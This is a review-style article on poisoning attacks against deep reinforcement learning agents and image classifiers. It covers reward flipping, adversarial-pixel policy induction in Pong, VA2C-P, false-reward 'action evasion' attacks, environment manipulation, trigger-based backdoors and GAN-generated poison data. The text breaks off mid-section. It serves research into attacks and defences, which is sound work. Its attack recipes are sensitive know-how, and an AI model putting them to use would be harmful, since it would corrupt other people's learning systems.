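# Poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning using generative adversarial networks

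## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained, and where an attacker can interfere

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have applied it to video games, the board game Go, robots and the control of communication networks. The decision-making program, called the agent, learns from a record of its observations, actions and rewards. A poisoning attack corrupts that record, or the model parameters computed from it, so that the agent behaves differently from how its designers intended. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other: one produces synthetic data, and the other tries to distinguish it from real data. An attacker could use a GAN to generate false experience that passes as genuine, although few published studies have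 used GANs this way.

### Learning from rewards

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, receives a number $r$, the reward, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$, which depends (apart from chance) only on $s$ and $a$. The four items $(s, a, r, s')$ make up one transition. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy, written $\pi$. A good policy maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

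$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward received now.

One way to find a good policy is to estimate the action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves as well as possible afterwards. An agent with accurate estimates only needs to pick the action with the highest value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to produce the estimates and trained it on seven Atari games. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four screen images as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one value for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with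 a small probability it acts at random to keep exploring.

Training moves each estimate towards a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Mnih and colleagues do this by gradient descent on the network's weights. If a table with one entry for each state and action replaces the network, the same step becomes the Q-learning update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right],$$

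where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that a single update closes.

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is +1, the discount factor is 0.9, the best value in the next state is also 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, the gap is 0.8, and the estimate rises to 2.08. If an attacker flips the reward to −1 and changes nothing else, the target drops to 0.8, the gap becomes −1.2, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.88.

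A difference of 0.2 matters only if it changes what the agent does. If a second action in the same state has a value of 1.95, the unpoisoned update leaves the first action with the highest value, while the poisoned update puts the second action on top. Later unpoisoned rewards easily undo one flipped reward, so a lasting change takes repeated flips. If the attacker flips a share $p$ of the rewards for this state and action, and the best next value stays at 2, the estimate settles around 2.8 − 2$p$, which falls below 1.95 once $p$ exceeds 42.5%. That is a large share of the rewards for one action in one state, but it may be a tiny share of all the training steps, and an attacker who knows which states matter can concentrate the corruption there. The corruption also affects other states, because this state's value feeds into the targets of the states that lead to it. In a neural network, all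 the estimates share the same weights, so an update for one state also shifts the values of others.

DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for this: consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data, each transition can be used in many updates, and mixing old and new behaviour keeps the learning from oscillating. The second reason matters most to an attacker, because poisoned transitions are reused too. Their buffer held the million most recent frames, and the algorithm as they describe it draws a batch of 32 after every step. Once the buffer is full, each transition, poisoned or not, is therefore used in about 32 updates on average before a newer one overwrites it.

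Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, because scores differ greatly from game to game. An attacker who falsifies the score before this clipping gains nothing from using enormous numbers, and can at most turn a reward of +1 into −1. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can write to the replay buffer, because rewards are clipped before they are stored there.

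In policy-gradient methods, the network instead gives the probabilities of the actions directly, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better it did than the average for that state, updates the policy in several passes over the batch, and collects fresh data with the new policy. A clip in the objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its old value in one round (20% in the setting that did best in their comparison). A PPO agent has no long-lived store of experience for an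 attacker to contaminate, and a false reward is used only in the few passes of one round, so the attacker has to keep corrupting the data. But a damaged policy also collects the next batch, so a bad round can still hurt the rounds after it.

### What an attacker can alter

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, examined how an adversary could reach each component of a deep reinforcement learning agent. They considered the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuator, which carries out the chosen action. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also include attacks on the model's parameters. The table lists the access that each point of attack requires.

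| What the attacker alters | Effect on training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The agent records a false state | The sensors, or the channel between sensors and agent |
| Actions | The agent records one action while the environment responds to another | The actuator or its command channel |
| Rewards | A false number enters the update target | The reward signal, or a measurement behind it |
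| Environment dynamics | The transitions are real but come from a changed environment | Physical or software control over part of the environment |
| Stored transitions | False records enter later training batches | Write access to the replay buffer or data set |
| Shared model parameters | False parameters enter the common model directly | Control of a participant in joint training |

Behzadan and Munir illustrate most of these with a self-driving car. A laser aimed at the camera corrupts the observations. If the reward depends on the distance to a destination, false GPS signals corrupt the reward without any access to the car's software. An attacker can change the environment by rearranging obstacles on the road. The replay buffer is harder to reach, since the attacker first needs a physical or software weakness in the car. An attacker does not need to corrupt every item of the transition.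 In *Execute Order 66* (2022), barely visible changes to the states in a very small fraction of the training data were enough for a successful attack in two test domains, without any change to the rewards.

Behzadan and Munir also distinguish modifying real experience from injecting new experience. A generator that invents whole transitions suits injection, but the attacker needs a way to insert those transitions into the agent's training data. An attacker who can only disturb a camera can't do this, however good the generator is.

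The same tampering can be a poisoning attack or a test-time attack, depending on when it happens. If the laser shines while the car is learning, the car may learn to drive badly and keep doing so after the laser is gone. If the laser shines after the car has finished learning, the car's parameters don't change, and the error lasts as long as the disturbance and its consequences. Agents that continue to learn while in use are vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

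Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's algorithm and parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Behzadan and Munir rightly treat knowledge of the environment separately, because an attacker can know a game's rules perfectly but know nothing about the program playing it. A black-box attacker can train a substitute agent on the same task, design the attack against the substitute, and then use it on the real victim. In an early test-time experiment, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of the disturbances designed for one DQN also worked on another.

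An attacker's least demanding goal is to lower the agent's return. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pursued this by corrupting the rewards at a small fraction of the training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. A more ambitious goal is to make the agent learn a particular target policy, as Xu and Singh (2023) attempted in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The third goal is to plant a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain pattern in the image, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker planned. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, that large networks can memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on clean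 ones, so ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a defender to detect poisoning from changes in the training data. In supervised learning, genuine data come from a fixed distribution, so a defender can look for the shift that poisoning causes. But a reinforcement learning agent constantly shifts its own data, as Behzadan and Munir stress, because it explores and because a better policy visits different states. A sudden run of unfamiliar transitions may come from an attack or from the agent reaching a new part of the game.

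### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, and the two play a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a real sample from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and $z$ is random noise from a simple distribution $p_z$. The generator turns the noise into a synthetic sample $G(z)$. The discriminator's output, $D(x)$, is its estimated probability that a sample is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many samples. The first term is highest when $D$ gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is highest when $D$ gives synthetic samples a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting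 the discriminator to raise $V$ and adjusting the generator to lower it. Early in training, the synthetic samples are poor and $D$ gives them probabilities near 0, so the generator learns almost nothing from the second term. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

The basic GAN gives no control over which sort of sample comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added that control by feeding an extra piece of information $y$ to both networks, which turns the objective into

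$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))].$$

In their first experiment, $y$ was a digit from 0 to 9 and the generator drew a handwritten version of it. For transitions, $y$ could be a state and an action, and the generator would produce a matching reward and next state. The discriminator would then judge whether that outcome is believable for that particular state and action, which is a stricter test than whether it is believable for some state and action.

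Zhao and colleagues list GANs among the methods that can produce synthetic samples close enough to legitimate data to evade detection. An attacker may also want a generator to save computation. The classical approach treats poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches for the most harmful data while an inner problem works out what the victim would learn from each candidate. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) argue in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* that this takes a great deal of computation and has limited use against deep networks. Training a generator is also computationally demanding, but it only has to be done once. Each new sample then takes one pass through the network, so the attacker can produce as many as the victim's buffer will hold.

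GAN training alone does not make the generated samples harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game between generator and discriminator reaches its optimum only when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every sample. An attacker who injected samples from that generator would be giving the victim more data like the data it already had. Real GANs fall short of this optimum, and a generator that collapses onto a few outputs could skew the training data enough to do some damage, but the damage would be accidental and the attacker would not control its direction.

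The flipped reward in the worked example does harm because it is combined with the wrong state and action. The state and action are genuine and −1 is an ordinary reward, so a discriminator that checked each item separately would accept them. A discriminator that evaluated the whole transition could learn that this action in this state normally earns +1. Making a transition more damaging therefore tends to make it less plausible, and the attacker has to include damage as an objective in the generator's training. Muñoz-González and colleagues did this by adding the target classifier to the game as a third component. Plausibility also depends on the detector, so a sample that passes the attacker's discriminator may still fail a test that the defender has designed differently.

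### Other training arrangements, and the state of the evidence

Some of the attacks concern agents that do not learn only from their own live experience. In federated learning, several participants train on their own private data and send only model parameters to a server, which averages them into a shared model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set and never interacts with the environment during training. A world model is a learned model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward, so an agent can plan or practise inside it.

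How an agent is trained affects what an attacker can realistically reach. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker influences only the data stream, from model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the parameters themselves, and treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat. That seems right for a single agent on a private machine. It is less clear for federated learning, where every participant routinely submits parameters and a malicious one needs no further access.

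Little published work uses GANs to poison reinforcement learners. Wu and colleagues concentrate on papers from 2021 to 2025, and their review of attacks describes no GAN-based poisoning. The most similar attack they describe uses adversarial imitation to copy a victim's policy, which steals the model without affecting its training. Their selection of papers is representative but not exhaustive, so this absence only suggests that such work is rare. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does describe a GAN-based poisoning attack, on federated DQN agents that switch mobile base stations into sleep modes to save energy. The GAN generates false model parameters, not invented transitions for a replay buffer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues know of no earlier use of a GAN for this purpose, and the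 earlier GAN attacks on federated learning that they cite produced false training data.

The evidence for that more literal combination comes from separate studies, each covering only part of it. The reward-poisoning attacks of Xu and colleagues are relevant to how much corruption a learning agent can tolerate, but they use no GAN. The GAN of Muñoz-González and colleagues produces poisoned training data, but its target is a classifier, which doesn't estimate future rewards. *SEBA* (2025) describes a GAN that alters images to lower a reinforcement learning agent's rewards, but the agent has already finished training, so its policy doesn't change.

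## Poisoning an agent while it learns online

An agent that learns online gathers its own training data, so an attacker has to corrupt the data as they arrive. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN as it learned to play Pong. Later work on this problem usually refers back to their paper.

### The policy induction attack

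The attacker in this experiment wants the agent to learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. It can change the pixels of the game screen but not the score, and each change must stay below a fixed size. It does not know the victim's network or parameters. It does know the format of the inputs, the reward function, and roughly how often the victim refreshes its target network. (Later versions of DQN keep this second copy of the network to compute the update targets, and freeze it between refreshes so that the targets do not move with every update.)

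The attack relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to change a network's output. Before the victim starts, the attacker trains a DQN of its own on the reversed game score, which yields a policy that loses as often as possible. It also sets up a replica, a further DQN with random weights, as its substitute for the victim. Once play begins, the attacker goes through the same cycle at every step:

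1. It observes the state, the victim's action, the reward and the next state.
2. It looks up the move that its losing policy would make in the next state.
3. It computes a small change to the pixels of the next state, so that the replica gives this losing move the highest value.
4. It trains the replica on the altered transition and shows the altered screen to the victim.

The altered screen affects the victim in two ways. First, it enters the replay buffer as the next state of the current transition, so the update target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s'+\delta, a')$ takes its maximum at the attacker's move ($\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\hat{Q}$ the target network). Second, the victim chooses its next action from the same screen. If the perturbation transfers from the replica to the victim, the victim plays the losing move itself, and does so more often as its random exploration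 declines.

An undisturbed DQN needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games against a modest computer opponent. Behzadan and Munir first used 100 pairs of consecutive states to test whether they could make such a network prefer a wrong move. One method of computing the disturbance succeeded every time throughout training. The success rate of a simpler one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 further observations. In the full attack, the victim's reward soon fell below that of the undisturbed agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the run.

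This result is weaker evidence of poisoning than it looks, because Behzadan and Munir measured the reward while the disturbances continued and did not report how the victim played on clean screens afterwards. The losses may therefore come partly from a damaged policy and partly from disturbed screens during play, as in a test-time attack. Damage to the policy is also likely to be limited because the attack does not alter the score. A victim that plays the losing move still receives −1, and its updates then lower the value of that move.

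The replica is the easiest part of the attack for a defender to disrupt. In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) added random noise to the victim's weights during training and found that adversarial examples then transferred less well between networks.

### Why a live learner is a difficult target

An attacker who corrupts a stored data set can examine all of it before choosing what to change. When the agent learns online, most of the data do not exist yet, and the attacker's actions affect what data are collected later. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small chain of states. In the first state, one action gives a lower reward than the other, so an attacker who wants to lower the victim's reward steers it towards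 that action. But the action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the victim. In the paper's experiments, random corruption also sometimes improved the victim's results.

This difficulty is smaller in online supervised learning. A misled spam filter still receives the same emails tomorrow, but a misled agent visits different states and so collects different experience. The same amount of corruption can therefore do more harm to a reinforcement learner, as Sun and colleagues point out, but the attacker has less control over the outcome.

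Several earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could plan ahead with a perfect model of the environment. That is realistic for a small grid world but not for most tasks that need a deep network. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the dynamics, can't try actions in the environment, and learns only from the victim's experience.

### VA2C-P: predicting the next update

Their attack, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), targets policy-gradient agents such as PPO. The attacker intercepts each batch of experience before the update, can alter its states, actions or rewards, and passes it on. The attacker may corrupt at most $C$ of the $K$ batches, and the total change to one batch may not exceed $\epsilon$.

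Ideally, the attacker would plan its corruption of all remaining batches together. Since the later batches are unknown, Sun and colleagues use a greedy attack, which changes only the current batch to do the most damage to the next policy. The attacker has to predict that policy, and a white-box attacker does so by copying the victim's parameters. The attacker that Sun and colleagues call black-box knows considerably more than the term usually implies. It cannot see the parameters, but it knows which algorithm the victim uses, so it trains an imitation of the victim with the same algorithm on the same data.

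The attacker also trains a critic, a network that estimates the return to expect from each state. The victim may have a critic of its own, but the victim's critic learns from corrupted data, while the attacker sees the true rewards before altering them. With the critic $\tilde{V}$, the attacker scores a candidate corruption by

$$L_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\check{\pi}(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\left(G(s,a) - \tilde{V}(s)\right)\right],$$

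where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\check{\pi}$ is the policy that the victim would have after the poisoned update, and $G$ is the true discounted return that followed the action. The bracket is positive for actions that turned out better than the critic expected. The attacker wants $L_A$ to be as low as possible, so it favours corruption that shifts probability away from those actions and towards the disappointing ones.

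The attacker needs a lot of computation to find that corruption. For a complicated learner such as PPO, there is no simple formula for how a change in one reward alters the next policy. The attacker therefore changes a reward slightly, runs a trial update on its copy of the victim, and records the effect on $L_A$. As Sun and colleagues write the algorithm, each step of the search needs 1,000 trial updates for a batch of 1,000 rewards. After each step, the attacker scales the corruption back if it exceeds $\epsilon$.

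The other decision is when to strike. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest corruption that changes the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount:

$$\phi_\delta = \inf\{\epsilon : \text{a corruption of size} \le \epsilon \text{ changes the updated policy by more than } \delta\}.$$

An update with a small radius is vulnerable. The size of the policy change is the largest difference in action probabilities between the clean and poisoned policies over all states. Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how much corruption below the radius can lower the return, but this limit can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and action probabilities that change by at most one percentage point, it still allows a loss of about six times the largest advantage of any action.

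The attacker fixes $\epsilon$, computes the clean and the poisoned next policy, and measures the average distance between them over the states in the batch. It uses this distance instead of calculating the radius itself. The attacker poisons the batch if the distance ranks high enough among those of earlier batches, and the required rank depends on how much of the budget is left. For example, an attacker that may poison 300 of 1,000 batches and has poisoned 100 by batch 500 can poison 200 of the remaining 500, so it poisons the current batch if the distance is in the top 40% so far.

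Sun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO and three other policy-gradient learners, averaging results over ten random seeds. The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander, and three simulated walking or running robots. VA2C-P lowered the victims' rewards much more than random corruption did. In almost every case, it also beat a version of itself that attacked at random times, which is good evidence that the timing rule works. The attack was still effective without access to the victim's parameters, but weaker. It was stronger when the attacker could choose for each batch whether to corrupt states, actions or rewards.

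VA2C-P also succeeded in imposing a target policy, "always go to the right", on CartPole and LunarLander. An FGSM-based adaptation of Behzadan and Munir's attack mostly failed, even with much larger disturbances and full access to the victim's parameters. A disturbance that ranks the wrong action just above the others is enough to make a DQN choose it, but a policy-gradient agent that assigns the wrong action a probability of 0.51 still chooses another action 49% of the time.

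The scheme suits agents with a replay buffer less well, because each update uses a random selection of old transitions. Sun and colleagues did significantly reduce the reward of soft actor-critic (SAC), a replay-based method for continuous actions such as motor forces. But their attacker could alter the batch that SAC had drawn for each update, and did so every time. An attacker who can only write to the buffer does not know when the victim will use the corrupted transitions.

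### Adversarial MDPs: fixing the false rewards in advance

VA2C-P has to follow the learner closely. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the reward function with a fixed, false one. The victim trains in what they call an adversarial MDP (Markov decision process), which has the real states, actions and dynamics but the attacker's rewards. The attacker only has to assume that the victim learns well, because a competent learner will find a near-optimal policy for whatever rewards it receives.

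Two conditions make such a false reward function efficient. First, policies that do well under the false rewards must do badly under the true ones. Second, the false and true rewards must agree for the actions the victim will eventually settle on, so that the attacker has to alter rewards only when the victim tries something else, which happens less and less often as it learns.

Xu and colleagues based two attacks on this idea, both of which start from a randomly generated policy. The action evasion attack penalises the victim whenever its action is close to the one the random policy would choose in that state. In some states this will be the right action, and in a maze with only one correct turning, a victim that learns to avoid it never gets out. If there are many routes to the exit, the victim takes another one. The action inducing attack covers this case by penalising every action except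 those close to the random policy's choice, so the victim learns to wander.

As a baseline, they corrupted rewards by the same amount at random times. If every episode has the same length, this lowers every policy's expected score equally and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged, so a good learner still finds the best one.

The experiments covered two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and PPO, SAC and two related methods on four simulated robots. They limited how many steps the attacker could corrupt, how much it could change a single reward and how much it could change rewards in total over an episode. For Hopper, a one-legged robot trained for 600,000 steps, the attacker could change a single reward by up to 25 and an episode's total by up to 2,500. The table gives the return of the victim's best policy at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC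 reached 3,496 and TD3, another replay-based method for continuous actions, reached 3,502.

| Victim and attack on Hopper | 0.1% of steps corrupted | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
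| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Action evasion at 2% of the steps, or 12,000 false rewards, left both agents earning almost no reward. But the damage did not grow steadily with the budget. At 0.1%, none of the attacks had much effect, and action inducing did less harm at 2% than at 1%. The two attacks also differed in strength from task to task. They usually worked on the DQN variants too. One of the exceptions was a variant on LunarLander, where Xu and colleagues suspect the victim did not learn well enough for their assumption to hold.

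Flipping the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker must corrupt every step. When Xu and colleagues allowed flips at only 1% of the steps on Hopper, the best TD3 policy still scored 3,157, and SAC scored 3,521, slightly more than without an attack. Researchers had used reward flipping to test a robust learning algorithm, and Xu and colleagues rightly warn that such a weak attack can make a defence look safer than it is.

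They also compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P, on a PPO agent learning to control a simulated swimmer. To be fair to VA2C-P, they ran both attacks with the code and per-batch corruption limits of Sun and colleagues. Average reward per episode was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under VA2C-P and 14.75 under action evasion. Computing the corruption for 600 episodes took about two hours with VA2C-P and a little over two minutes with action evasion. When the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, the reward fell to −2.16, but a black-box attacker would not normally have an expert policy. They tested only one task, they had developed the winning attack themselves, and PPO learned less well in this code than in the code they wrote. The difference in computing time is more convincing than the difference in reward because it follows from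 the design of action evasion, which consults a stored policy once per step and makes no trial updates.

The attacks of Xu and colleagues can only lower performance. Xu and Singh extended the idea to a chosen target policy $\pi^\dagger$ by making the penalty proportional to the distance from the target action:

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta \cdot d(a, \pi^\dagger(s)).$$

$d$ runs from 0 for the target action to 1 for the most distant one, and $\Delta$ is the largest penalty. If a competent learner's average distance from the optimal actions is at most $\delta$, except with probability $p$, the total corruption over $T$ steps is at most $(\delta + p)\,T\Delta$. With $\delta$ at 5% and $p$ at 1%, this is 6% of the corruption from applying the full penalty at every step. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tying false rewards to a trigger.

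### Changing the environment instead of the record

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) studies an attacker that adjusts hidden properties of the training environment, such as friction or gravity, so that the victim learns a target policy. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are small changes to the environment. Its penalty grows with the size of those changes and with the distance between the victim's behaviour and the target.

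The attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm or how the hidden properties affect the dynamics, so it trains an encoder, a network that compresses the victim's recent states and actions into a short vector. Two other networks predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state from that vector, which forces the encoder to keep the relevant information. The attacker then compares the victim's vector with the vector for the behaviour it wants. On a grid-world navigation task, the attack performed about as well as an earlier white-box attack, and it also worked on a deep reinforcement learning agent in a continuous control task. The attacker develops its strategy over repeated rounds, each restarting from the natural environment, so it seems to need a victim it can watch learn many times.

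### When false rewards cannot do the job cheaply

These experiments show that attacks can succeed under particular conditions, but they do not show whether some tasks resist reward poisoning altogether. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear functions of a fixed list of features $\phi(s,a)$ of the state and action. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is a list of weights.

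They count a task as attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all of $T$ episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. The cost per episode then shrinks towards zero. This has to work against any no-regret learner, meaning any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy disappears over time. To test for it, one looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

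$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon, \\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h, \\
& \|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two conditions apply at every state that the target policy visits. The first makes the target action better than every other action $a$ by at least $\epsilon$. The second leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker doesn't alter any rewards while the learner takes the target action. Xu and colleagues use the same principle to limit how much their attacks tamper with the learner's training. The last condition limits the size of the false weights, where $d$ is the number of features. The task is attackable for this target exactly when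 $\epsilon^*$ is greater than zero.

A one-step task with three speeds shows how the features can protect a learner. Suppose the reward is a constant plus a multiple of the speed, and the true rewards are 0.9 for slow, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for fast. To teach the learner to go fast, the attacker leaves the reward for fast at 0.3 and reports 0.2 for medium and 0.1 for slow. These rewards still lie on a straight line, so the learner soon prefers fast, and the attacker then has little left to change. But the attacker can't make the learner rate medium as strictly best with any choice of rewards, because a learner that represents rewards as a straight line always places medium halfway between the other two.

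Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, no attack that uses little total tampering works on at least one standard learner with no special defences. In small tasks where each state-action pair has its own feature, the obstacle is the limit on how far the attacker may change each reward, and a target becomes attackable once that limit passes a threshold.

Those results assume an attacker who knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate it. The attack cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes, so 16 times as many episodes raise it about 8 times. The guarantee covers one family of learners that build an optimistic model of the environment, and only the states that the attacker has managed to check. An attack may still exist even if the procedure fails to find one.

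To test the theory, they used a neural network to learn approximately linear versions of three control tasks, then ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. They collected 100 versions of each task that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacker achieved its target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

The test therefore predicts outcomes well for the learned versions of the tasks. But the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, depending on the features the network learned. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original task. Their conclusion still claims accurate predictions for the original environments, which is more than these experiments support.

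The gap is even wider for deep reinforcement learning. A DQN or PPO agent adjusts its features throughout training, and a deep network can easily represent a reward that peaks at medium speed. The theory also doesn't establish that such agents are no-regret learners. In addition, the robustness result concerns one exact target policy. An attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly can choose among many policies, some of which may take little poisoning to induce.

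### What a generator would have to do

A GAN trained once, on the victim's early experience, would generate transitions like the ones in that experience, which in Pong are mostly missed balls. After a million steps the victim is playing longer rallies, so the synthetic transitions would stand out among the new ones and would mostly show situations the victim no longer gets into. The attacker would have to keep retraining the generator and discriminator on fresh experience, which would use up much of the computation that the generator saves.

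The measure of damage would need updating too. A false transition that changes the victim's preferred action at one point in training may have no effect later, when the victim's value estimates have changed. VA2C-P deals with this by updating its critic and its copy of the victim with every batch, and a generator would need a similar signal. The attack also adds to the shift, because once it starts to work, the victim visits different states, and the discriminator's "real" data come from an agent that the attacker has already misled.

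An attacker who falsifies only rewards may gain too little from a generator to justify using one. The false reward functions of Xu and colleagues apply to every state and action, including those the victim has not reached yet, so they never need retraining. However, the false rewards can look implausible. On Hopper, the penalty is 25, while the best policy earns an average reward of about 4 per step, so a defender who knew the normal range of rewards could probably spot it. Behzadan and Munir, Sun and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all limited the size or frequency of the corruption, but none ran a detector on the corrupted data. A generator is more useful to an attacker who falsifies observations or invents whole transitions, because the state, action, reward and next state must fit together and a simple penalty rule cannot produce them.

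## GANs that generate poisoned data for classifiers

Most published poisoning generators attack image classifiers, which are easier targets than reinforcement learners because the training set stays fixed while the attacker works and every image is labeled with its correct class.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Suppose an attacker can add a set of poison points $D_c$ to the training data $D_{tr}$ of a classifier with weights $w$. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the exact form of the two-level, or bi-level, problem behind the classical attacks:

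$$\max_{D_c}\ L(D_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_c,\, w).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on the mixture of genuine and poisoned data. The outer problem measures the damage as the loss on clean validation data $D_{val}$. To cause a particular mistake, such as classifying a 3 as a 5, the attacker replaces the validation labels with the wrong labels it wants the classifier to predict and minimises the loss on those.

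The poison points affect the outer problem only through the trained weights. To find out whether darkening one pixel makes a poison image more harmful, the attacker has to know how the trained classifier would change in response. The attacker could retrain the classifier for every candidate, but that would take far too long.

When attacking simpler models, such as support vector machines, the attacker can use the fact that the loss has zero slope at the end of training to derive a formula for how the weights shift when the data change. For a neural network, the formula involves inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The attacker can avoid writing the matrix out, but *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that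 some methods for doing so still need a lot of time and memory.

In back-gradient optimisation, the attacker instead trains the classifier by gradient descent and then runs the training backwards, recovering each earlier set of weights from the later one. This lets the attacker calculate how the poison affects the final loss without storing every intermediate state. The method is general, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the 2017 experiments applied it only to a single-layer network. The same survey describes two methods from 2020 that go further. MetaPoison extends differentiation through training steps to realistic networks, and a later method adjusts the poison until training on it pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants. The claim that bi-level poisoning is too slow for deep networks is now too strong, though it was reasonable when researchers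 began to use generators.

### A generator in place of the search

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) compares a brute-force search with a generator. The attacker knows the target network's structure and weights, and can insert any image with any label.

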